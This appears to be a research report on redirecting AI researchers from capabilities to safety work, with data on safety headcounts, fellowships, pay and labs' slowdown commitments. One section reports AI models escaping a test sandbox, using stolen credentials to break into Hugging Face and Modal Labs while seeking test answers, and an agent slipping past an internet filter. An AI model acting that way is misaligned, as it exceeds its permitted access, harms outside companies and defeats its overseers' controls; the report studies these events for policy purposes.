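LEAG's deal handles this uncertainty better. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, Germany first compensates the company for extra costs such as support for employees and work on closed mines. When each plant closes, a formula will determine LEAG's lost profits, up to a fixed limit. If lignite has become unprofitable by then, the public should pay less. A buyout of AI assets could use the same approach, since ten-year forecasts of AI profits are even less reliable than forecasts of electricity prices.

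### Negotiation compared with an auction

The negotiated payment to RWE comes to about €295,000 per megawatt of capacity it agreed to close. That is no guide to what closing a hard-coal plant should cost, because lignite plants are cheaper to run and closing them also affects mines. But an auction at least makes owners compete to accept less. In the lignite negotiations, the two owners knew far more about their costs than the government did, and neither had to worry that a rival would take its place.

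The auctions also cleared legal review faster. The European Commission raised no objection to the hard-coal scheme in November 2020, according to the legal publisher Lexxion. RWE's deal took until 2023. LEAG's took until 18 November 2025, according to Enerdata's *EU Commission approves €1.75bn German plan to close lignite-fire power plants*. But negotiation let Germany plan each closure around electricity supplies, mines and jobs.

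Negotiation reduced the risk of lawsuits, since RWE promised in its contract not to sue. Environmental groups and smaller competitors still attacked the payments as subsidies. An auction may provoke less resistance from owners, because each decides how much to ask for, but it gives workers and regions no say. Neither method can replace the separate agreements with unions and local governments.

### Whether the promised aid arrived

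The closures are easier to confirm than the aid. Coal's share of Spanish electricity fell from 14.3 percent in 2018 to 2.8 percent in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*. That fall does not show whether the municipalities received their money or former miners found work. The 2019 vote came too early to show how people would react to late aid.

In Germany, some of the regional money went to projects far from the mining towns, according to ProPublica's *What Germany’s Effort to Leave Coal Behind Can Teach the U.S.* Residents could reasonably see this as a broken promise even if the government spent the full €40 billion. The owners also had to wait for compensation, and RWE had closed six units before the European Commission allowed Germany to pay it anything.

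None of the voting studies compares places where aid arrived with places where it did not, so none measures the effect of a broken promise. The commitment problem is a reason to expect trouble, because workers have little bargaining power once their mine has closed. Gaikwad and colleagues also warn that low trust could make people doubt long-term promises of compensation. A delay might therefore harm the next agreement more than the current one.

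### Why an AI lab is harder to close than a mine

Coal owners and workers accepted deals partly because their industry had poor prospects. Bolet and colleagues think agreements like Spain's are more likely where the industry is already weak, its unions and businesses are well organised, and the government can afford the cost. Frontier labs, by contrast, are growing and have few unions. There are also only a few of them, so an auction to close them would lack competition, as one for lignite would.

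The offers to miners are hard to copy for capabilities researchers, because most researchers are decades from retirement. Spain and Germany could remove many workers from coal by letting them retire early, and few of them would later return to a mine. A researcher who took a similar payment at 32 could join another lab when the payment's conditions ended.

A mine also cannot move, and an inspector can easily see whether it has closed. But AI staff can change employers or countries, and a company can copy its code in minutes and rent computing power elsewhere. Paying one lab to close a training team might therefore mostly help its competitors.

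When a German coal power station closes, another European company could use its leftover carbon permits to pollute more. Germany promised to cancel enough permits to match the extra reduction in emissions. Paying a lab to stop AI training raises a more serious version of this problem, because other labs could hire its staff and use its chips. The payment would need a similar limit on total training.

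## Who moves between AI capabilities and AI safety work

There is no record of researchers moving from AI capabilities to safety like the one Spain used to count the miners who left coal. Spain knew which mines had closed and who worked in them, whereas AI researchers can switch to safety without changing employers. The main counts of safety staff come from an online spreadsheet and a newspaper column. Training programmes keep better data, but mostly about people who are new to the field.

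### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists safety staff by employer. It estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research in 2025, and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The technical count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* covers alignment, security, interpretability and evaluation, including work on misuse. These are some of the employers on the list:

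| Employer | Technical staff | Non-technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 40 | not listed |
| METR, which tests AI models | 31 | not listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | not listed |
| European AI Office | not listed | 50 |

On these figures, the four companies in the table employ only 15 percent of technical safety researchers, and a British government institute has a larger team than any of them. But the company figures are probably too low. The author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made an "intuitive guess" for each organisation. This method misses people who work on safety only part of the time. One reader replied that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author keeps revising the estimates for past years upward, and suggested that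 the true current total could be 50 to 100 percent higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* gives a much higher figure for the labs. According to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI had two or three.

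The spreadsheet lists only 25 people at OpenAI, including non-technical staff. OpenAI may have hired more people between the two counts, but different definitions probably explain most of the eightfold gap. Olson doesn't define "safety", and a count that includes content moderators and people who test products for abuse will be far larger than one based on published alignment research.

Neither count gives the number of capabilities researchers. The other 10,600 or so employees in Olson's total include salespeople, lawyers and accountants. If a quarter of them worked on capabilities, the labs would have about seven capabilities researchers for each safety employee, or about 14 if half did.

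It is also unclear which field is growing faster. The spreadsheet's trend line implies that technical safety staff grew by 21 percent a year, and a reader estimated 30 to 40 percent for capabilities. If safety grew by 21 percent a year and capabilities by 35 percent, the ratio of capabilities to safety staff would rise by about 70 percent in five years. The 21 percent is probably too low, though, because the spreadsheet assigns each organisation its current size in every year since its founding. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind as early as 2010. This overstates the field's early size and hides the growth of existing teams.

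Headcounts will become less informative as AI systems do more of the research. Ten safety researchers with plenty of computing power might achieve more than fifty with very little. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI does and how they divide their computing power.

### How newcomers enter the field

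Many people enter safety research through a fellowship, a short paid placement with an experienced mentor. One of the best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which takes about 120 fellows at a time. Its mentors come from frontier labs, government institutes and non-profit groups. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, fellows receive $15,000 for 12 weeks, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals.

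MATS has far more applicants than places. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications for summer 2026. A first screening by a language model left 1,991, and scoring and the applicants' choice of projects reduced these to 804. Mentors ranked 189 people; 126 received offers (5.7 percent of all applicants) and 63 joined a waiting list.

MATS's selection process favours people whose experience is close to safety research. In its largest track, research skills count for half of an applicant's score. MATS multiplies the research score by 1 if the applicant's past work is directly relevant to the chosen projects, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. Someone with 80 out of 100 for research would therefore lose 6 points from the total for adjacent experience and 16 for distant experience.

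MATS (2026) also found that a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type of reference. A capabilities engineer may know a lot about training large models but have nobody in safety who can write them a reference. These criteria may be sensible for choosing fellows who can start quickly, but a programme meant to redirect capabilities researchers would need different criteria.

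MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years. About 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and about 10 percent have co-founded safety start-ups. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61 percent of one earlier group were working full-time on safety within five months, many as independent researchers, and that 17 percent had not found a job. Most of the group had hoped to join a frontier lab, but none of those who planned to join one had clearly done so. Judging by the percentages, the group had only about 18 people, so one person's career could change any of these figures by about six points.

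Labs also train newcomers. Anthropic started its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and now runs several groups a year. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, fellows receive $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month for computing. MATS pays $1,250 a week but also covers housing. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that 25 to 50 percent of fellows in earlier groups received full-time job offers from Anthropic. An independent programme that wants to keep talented people outside the labs has to compete with that pay and those job prospects.

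A newcomer adds one person to safety research without taking anyone out of capabilities work. The directed-research model had a fixed number of scientists, but fellowships bring in students and people from other professions. Some of them might otherwise have taken capabilities jobs, so fellowships may reduce the labs' supply of recruits. Fellowships could also increase it, because a stronger résumé can help in applying for either kind of job. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 30 people said the programme had strengthened theirs.

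MATS attracts senior researchers and technical leads from industry, some of whom may have left capabilities teams. The 80 percent figure does not distinguish them from students who had always planned to work on safety.

### Whether fellowships change careers

High placement rates do not prove that fellowships change careers. People selected over 2,000 other applicants are talented and usually keen to work on safety, so many would probably have gone into the field anyway. MATS also found that returning applicants did better than first-time ones, which suggests that some rejected people keep preparing for a safety career. Successful alumni were also more likely to answer the alumni survey, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound.

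A better test would use Ganguli's method, comparing the later careers of the lowest-ranked applicants who received offers with those of the highest-ranked people on the waiting list. With only 63 people on the waiting list, one year's results would be imprecise, so MATS would need to combine several years.

The earlier cut-off, based on application scores, would be much less useful for this. Mentors almost never rank applicants who barely pass it, so those just above and just below the line have nearly the same chance of a place.

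### People who left capabilities work

The best-known researchers who moved from capabilities to safety are very senior. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, turned to safety and in 2025 launched LawZero, a non-profit research group. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists it with ten staff. Bengio was a professor with an established reputation, so he had less to lose than a mid-career researcher at a lab.

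A capabilities researcher's move to safety work can be brief, so a funder who pays for one may get only a few months of safety research. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and helped create ChatGPT, left for Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment. He left Anthropic about six months later and then joined Thinking Machines Lab, a new company that builds AI models.

The most widely read resignation by a capabilities researcher was Jacob Coxon's, in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a large model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. Newton (2026) recounts in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

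According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have started to vest. He still had equity in OpenAI, so he was not giving up everything he had earned in AI. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation, which made his warning more credible. If a fund had paid him to resign, critics could have said that he was speaking for money.

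Coxon's resignation took one person out of capabilities research but did not by itself add anyone to safety research. It is also a poor guide to what other researchers would do. Mills notes that researchers who had resigned over safety elsewhere, particularly at Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. The news rarely covers people who consider leaving but decide they cannot afford to, or people who move because they find safety research more interesting.

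Many moves into safety work may be transfers within a lab. Safety teams need engineers who know the company's systems, and they can find them most easily on its other teams. Outsiders would struggle to count these transfers, and managers can reverse them when a new model falls behind schedule.

### Moves in the other direction

People also move from safety towards capabilities, and Anthropic is the most important example. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. Their company now trains some of the world's most capable models, so their departure gave the AI race another strong competitor. Individual researchers may also move because a lab's capabilities team can offer them similar technical problems and much more computing power.

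Others leave the labs' safety teams altogether. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly within a week in February. According to Newton, one of them was distressed by the pace of AI progress and Anthropic's part in it, and planned to study poetry. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left that autumn. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he then argued in The Atlantic for running AI labs like nuclear plants.

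These departures are a loss to the labs' safety teams, at least until the companies replace the people who left. They may still help safety overall if someone like Robinson has more influence outside the labs. A record of job changes would show one fewer lab safety employee in each case, but not whether the person's later work mattered more than their work at the lab.

### Whom it is worth moving

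Capabilities research probably employs far more people than safety research, so each researcher who switches to safety changes the safety workforce by a larger percentage than the capabilities workforce. If there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and 100 people switch to safety, the safety workforce grows by 10 percent and the capabilities workforce shrinks by 1 percent. If progress in each field depends on the percentage change in its workforce, most of the benefit comes from adding people to safety. A funder could get nearly the same benefit by bringing 100 equally able newcomers into safety, which would cost far less.

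The case for recruiting capabilities researchers is stronger if a small group produces most of the progress. If the group has 500 members, persuading 100 to leave would remove a fifth of it. Senior recruits could also mentor junior researchers, since safety research has plenty of junior applicants but too few experienced people to supervise them. But senior researchers' pay is the hardest to match.

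### What a capabilities researcher gives up

Competition for talent in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after AI researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). One $300 million package would be enough to employ 600 safety researchers for a year at $500,000 each, which is about the number listed in the spreadsheet for the whole technical safety field.

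A more typical researcher would still be expensive to redirect. Suppose someone has $3 million in unvested shares, earns $600,000 a year in cash and could earn $250,000 at a non-profit. Moving would cost them just over $4 million over three years. That money would cover the stipends and computing budgets of 150 MATS fellows, or pay for 40 newcomers if each cost $100,000 including housing and staff.

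A researcher's own safety is unlikely to make up for a loss of that size. Suppose the researcher would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 risk of death. If their safety work reduced the risk of a fatal catastrophe by one in a million, the benefit to them would be worth about $10. Most of the motive has to come from concern for other people, interest in the work or the respect of colleagues. Those who have already accepted a pay cut probably feel these motives unusually strongly, so their decisions are a poor guide to how much money would persuade everyone else.

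### How shares and contracts hold people in place

Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay, and companies can maintain it by granting new shares as the old ones vest. Suppose an award worth $4 million vests evenly over four years. Someone who leaves after two years keeps $2 million and loses $2 million. If the company grants another $2 million at that point, the employee would again lose $4 million by leaving. If an outside funder offers to cover the loss, it may therefore grow while they negotiate.

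Two developments have made it easier for researchers to leave AI labs. Curi reports that top researchers have obtained favourable vesting schedules, and faster vesting means they forfeit fewer shares when they leave. Some can also sell their shares, and a researcher who has sold $5 million of them can afford to work for a non-profit salary. Anthropic's IPO could therefore free more people to work on safety than any grant programme, at no cost to a funder, though they could equally retire or start another AI company.

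Labs can also use *non-compete clauses*, which bar employees from working for a rival for a set time after they leave. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most of these clauses. Britain allows them if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used clauses of up to a year for some of its British staff and paid them during that time. People on such leave might be unusually cheap to recruit into safety research if their contracts allowed it, because the lab would still be paying them.

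### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that people who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the terms and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then removed the non-criticism clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. In 2026 Coxon could publicly accuse OpenAI of acting irresponsibly while still holding its equity.

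The dispute matters for any scheme that pays researchers to change jobs, because a funder's contract could also restrict what recipients say. An employee who has once had to choose between money and speaking freely may be suspicious of such restrictions, and would find a payment without them easier to trust.

### Safety work funded by lab shares

Employees can also support safety without leaving, by donating part of what they earn. Anthropic's staff held $270 billion in options and share awards after the IPO. If a technical safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, one percent of that sum would fund all 600 in the spreadsheet for nine years.

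Much of this money has been pledged but not yet given. Besides the founders' pledges, Anthropic has offered to match some of the shares that employees pledge to charity. Recipients may spend the money on global health or other causes, and the value of pledged shares depends on the price at which they are sold.

Donations of this kind also give safety groups a financial stake in the AI boom. A charity that expects $10 million of Anthropic shares loses $5 million if a slowdown halves their price. It may hesitate to campaign for a slowdown, or to criticise the company whose staff fund it. Selling donated shares at once protects the money already received, but the value of future gifts still depends on the share price.

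Pho and Waldron (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI employees who made political donations had sided with Anthropic instead of their own leadership. These donors opposed their leaders' politics even though their employer gains from rapid AI development. However, people who donate tend to have stronger political views than their colleagues, so the donations are weak evidence of what the rest of the staff think.

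### Whether labs would pay for the same work anyway

Labs have commercial reasons to do some safety research, since a model that leaks private data or attacks another company will drive away customers. A lab should keep hiring safety researchers until the next hire would cost more than they save. Suppose it reaches that point at 100 researchers. If a charity then pays 20 people elsewhere to do the same work and publishes the results, the lab needs only 80, so the total is still 100 and the charity has saved the lab money.

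The same reasoning applies to a person who takes one of those 100 jobs. If the lab would otherwise have hired someone who could do 80 percent as much useful work, taking the job adds only a fifth of a researcher's work to the field.

Another version of this argument, which gained force in 2026, is that safety work might weaken the pressure for stricter rules by preventing small public failures. After OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, labs had more reason to spend on security and governments had more reason to intervene. Basing policy on this argument is risky because the accidents it would tolerate can hurt people. The argument also fails once AI systems could do irreversible harm.

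The argument is more useful for deciding what to fund. It favours work that a lab has little commercial reason to do, such as developing methods for controlling systems much more capable than today's or ways to check whether countries are keeping an AI treaty. A capabilities researcher who moved into this work would be less likely to displace someone the lab was about to hire.

Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that lab safety jobs do more harm than good. Safety techniques can make models easier to sell, and managers can reassign safety staff to commercial work. A visible safety team also helps a lab recruit idealistic capabilities researchers and win over politicians.

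Some evidence suggests that a lab's concern about safety helps it recruit and keep researchers. Newton writes that the sense of doom at Anthropic attracts talent, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety to keep their best researchers. A grant that pays for a lab's safety team could therefore help the lab keep its capabilities team.

In reply to Ellen, the career advice group 80,000 Hours said that lab jobs, even outside safety, can be the best step for some people. Another reader argued that if concerned researchers refuse these jobs, the labs will fill them with less skilled people who care less about the danger. The same reader thought that a worried capabilities researcher would be harder to dismiss than a worried safety specialist, because worrying is the specialist's job.

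The reaction to Coxon fits that prediction. His post received 159 million views, whereas Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had given similar warnings for years with much less effect. Timing also helped, because Coxon resigned after a series of alarming incidents. Hubinger's post agreeing with him received 41 million views.

Staff can also influence a lab from inside, and the most sought-after researchers have the most power to do so. OpenAI researchers told Curi that they had helped move the company towards accepting regulation, while the company said its positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. A junior safety researcher whom the lab could replace in a month has much less leverage. A job taken for its influence on the lab may therefore be worthwhile only for someone senior.

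Nobody has measured how much outside funding replaces the labs' own spending on safety. Measuring this would require a lab's safety budget before and after the funding arrived, and a good estimate of what the lab had planned to spend. Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators monitor measures such as its allocation of computing power, which could provide some of this data. A funder could require a lab to maintain its own safety spending, but a lab that was about to double its safety team could accept this condition and still cancel the expansion.

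This problem is most serious when people change teams within a lab. Suppose a fund pays for ten capabilities researchers to join their lab's safety team. The lab hires ten replacements and cancels ten safety posts it had planned to fill. Ten people have changed careers, but both teams are the same size as they would have been without the payment, and the lab has saved ten salaries.

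## How AI labs and their staff have acted on slowing down

A lab that already wanted a shift to safety would not need to be paid to accept it. In 2026 the leading labs endorsed slowing AI development if it became necessary, and more than a thousand of their staff signed a statement about it. But an endorsement requires little of a lab, and the same companies kept releasing stronger models and lobbying over the laws that would bind them. Their concessions and the measures they opposed are better evidence than their endorsements of how hard they would resist a shift to safety.

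### The breach at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable research system. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in a *sandbox*, a sealed environment that should have kept them off the internet.

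*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials and other weaknesses to get into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the models also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

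Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in afterwards, thought the models were trying to get a high score and were not pursuing a longer-term plan. This is only partly reassuring, because labs train all their models to get high scores.

The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside tester had left internet access open by mistake, so the models reached those systems without escaping.

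### What the staff asked for

Lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical tools and oversight needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI systems take over AI research. Such tools might let outsiders check how much computing power a company is using for training.

The signatories did not ask any company to pause or slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause rather than an actual pause, because their employers thought they might be close to automating AI research, and progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of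 its code.

The narrow request attracted people who disagreed about much else. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes one OpenAI signatory who opposed stopping and another, Micah Carroll, who thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, complained that the wording played down the threat. A signature is therefore evidence that someone wanted to prepare for a slowdown, but little evidence of whether they would have accepted one that summer.

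OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Staff were therefore hardly acting against management, and unsurprisingly the request did not require the companies to give anything up.

### Who signed

*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), shows 1,134 names on the first day, including 267 anonymous ones. Anthropic employees made up 47 percent of them. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 names by 30 July, and the software developer and blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. Fortune (2026) still put the total at more than 1,300 in September, so most of the support probably came in the first week.

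Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures:

| Employer | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google staff figure seems to cover only DeepMind, but some signatories worked elsewhere in Google, so the share of DeepMind staff who signed was probably lower. Meta had 62 signatories on the first day.

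Senior people signed at much higher rates than these percentages. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of its other co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines Lab. People whose job was to make models more capable also signed, including OpenAI's pretraining systems lead. One OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, said he used to wish big training improvements were easier to find and now half wished they were harder.

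The other 96 percent of staff may not have heard of the statement in time, or may have disliked signing things, so their not signing isn't evidence that they opposed it. Signing was fairly safe at a company that had endorsed the text, but probably riskier at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs that same day for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Jacob Coxon gave up far more than most, because he signed as an Anthropic employee and then resigned before his shares began to vest.

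### Why they said no lab could slow alone

The statement blamed "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries. If one lab slows down, a rival may build the dangerous system almost as soon. Gan's simulation of three labs supports part of this, because when one lab slowed, the other two slowed only partly.

The same reasoning applies between countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An international agreement might address his concern, but only if each country could check what the other was doing.

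Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the signatories who ran AI companies "could just stop", and nothing prevented them from doing so. PC Gamer reported that Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became dangerous before suitable safeguards were ready, but had since dropped the promise. The company may have sincerely concluded that pausing alone was useless, but a lab that didn't want to pause would have given the same reason.

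Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes a company putting safety ahead of speed in its own decisions from an industry setting up a process to stop its members racing. Only the industry process needs rivals or governments to cooperate. By the end of the summer, both labs had put safety ahead of speed in some of their own decisions.

### What the pauses cost

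The labs interrupted their work at least four times in 2026. Most of the interruptions affected *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the tasks it used for reinforcement learning | About a month |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
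| Anthropic, announced in August | The riskier reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to hack well-protected systems without human guidance. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold indefinitely. That may have delayed its work more than the two-week pause did, but we can't tell without knowing when the run would have started.

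OpenAI's new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it watches. If running those models took a third of OpenAI's computing, for example, monitoring would take about 7 percent of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for the monitoring, so OpenAI's owners will pay for it.

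In mid-August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. The two statements are compatible, because a lab can stop some tasks and continue training on others, but the first gave outsiders little idea of what was happening inside the company.

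OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then suspended the other work with its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and retested the system, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed work on 1 October and barred live internet access from frontier training.

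The labs probably lost real progress to these pauses, but the pauses are weak evidence that the labs would accept a longer slowdown. A company whose models have just hacked someone has reasons to stop and fix its security even if it doesn't care about pacing. It risks lawsuits, and both labs were preparing to go public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Each company also decided for itself when it had done enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead.

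Anthropic's response in April came closest to the redirection of staff that a safety-centred transition would require. The company moved about 150 product engineers, roughly 3 percent of its workforce, to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. These people kept their jobs and pay, so nobody had to compensate them for lost shares. The move was cheap partly because it was temporary. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

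The labs had slowed some training, but not enough to stop the race between them, and they kept releasing models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cyber danger, the company's highest rating and one it had never given a model before. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. Within a week it had revealed that a still more powerful unreleased model had proved a famous mathematical conjecture. Anthropic reportedly launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK AI Security Institute test it first, the first time it had left the institute out (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

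### The computing power OpenAI promised in 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, but nobody outside the company could check whether it kept that promise.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to 20 percent. Leike moved to Anthropic and later signed "Pacing the Frontier".

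Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have mattered less each year. The 20 percent applied to the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. If that computing power then grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2 percent of the new total. A funder or regulator who wanted a lasting commitment would have to set it as a share of the lab's current computing power and have someone outside the lab measure it.

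### Bills and election money

A lab's position on a particular bill is more informative than its general view of pacing, because a bill imposes specific duties. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to follow safety plans and submit to outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies publicly supported the bill, including some from companies that opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder law that mainly requires labs to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Newsom signed it.

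Outside audits remained a point of conflict in 2026. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, had accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat audit requirements in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require. Bores was not neutral, since an industry-funded group had campaigned against him when he ran for Congress.

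The political group Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The Wall Street Journal named the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the group's backers. It supported candidates who opposed strict AI rules, especially at the state level. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action. The donation was an unusually clear example of a costly act by a lab, although it equaled less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue at the rate the company reached that summer.

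Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November elections and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI was decisive in few races. Later that month Brockman and Altman jointly called for limits on superintelligence. Brockman may have changed his mind, or he may support national limits and still oppose state laws.

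Anthropic's draft bill disappointed many people who had considered the company an ally. Anthropic had been circulating the confidential draft in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

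That draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public support for pacing, because by the time a danger is imminent enough to prove in court, it may be too late to pace anything. The company may have wanted a weak bill, or it may have thought a stronger one could not pass under a president who opposed strict regulation. Its negotiations with Congress would show which, but they are private.

### The antitrust suit

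On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws urged the labs to set up a pacing framework immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the labs to negotiate the framework jointly and let third parties verify it. They feared that governments would act too slowly.

Fifteen days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders had illegally made a similar agreement to slow AI development. The subscribers pointed to the leaders' public statements in favour of a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

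American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors because such agreements can leave customers with worse products or higher prices. If four carmakers agreed not to improve their engines for two years, buyers would lose the better cars that competition would have produced. A court could see an agreement to delay stronger AI models in a similar way, even if the companies' motive was safety. But the subscribers who sued have to show there was an agreement. Rivals who separately say they favour a slowdown have not necessarily made one, and both labs were still releasing new models at the time of the suit.

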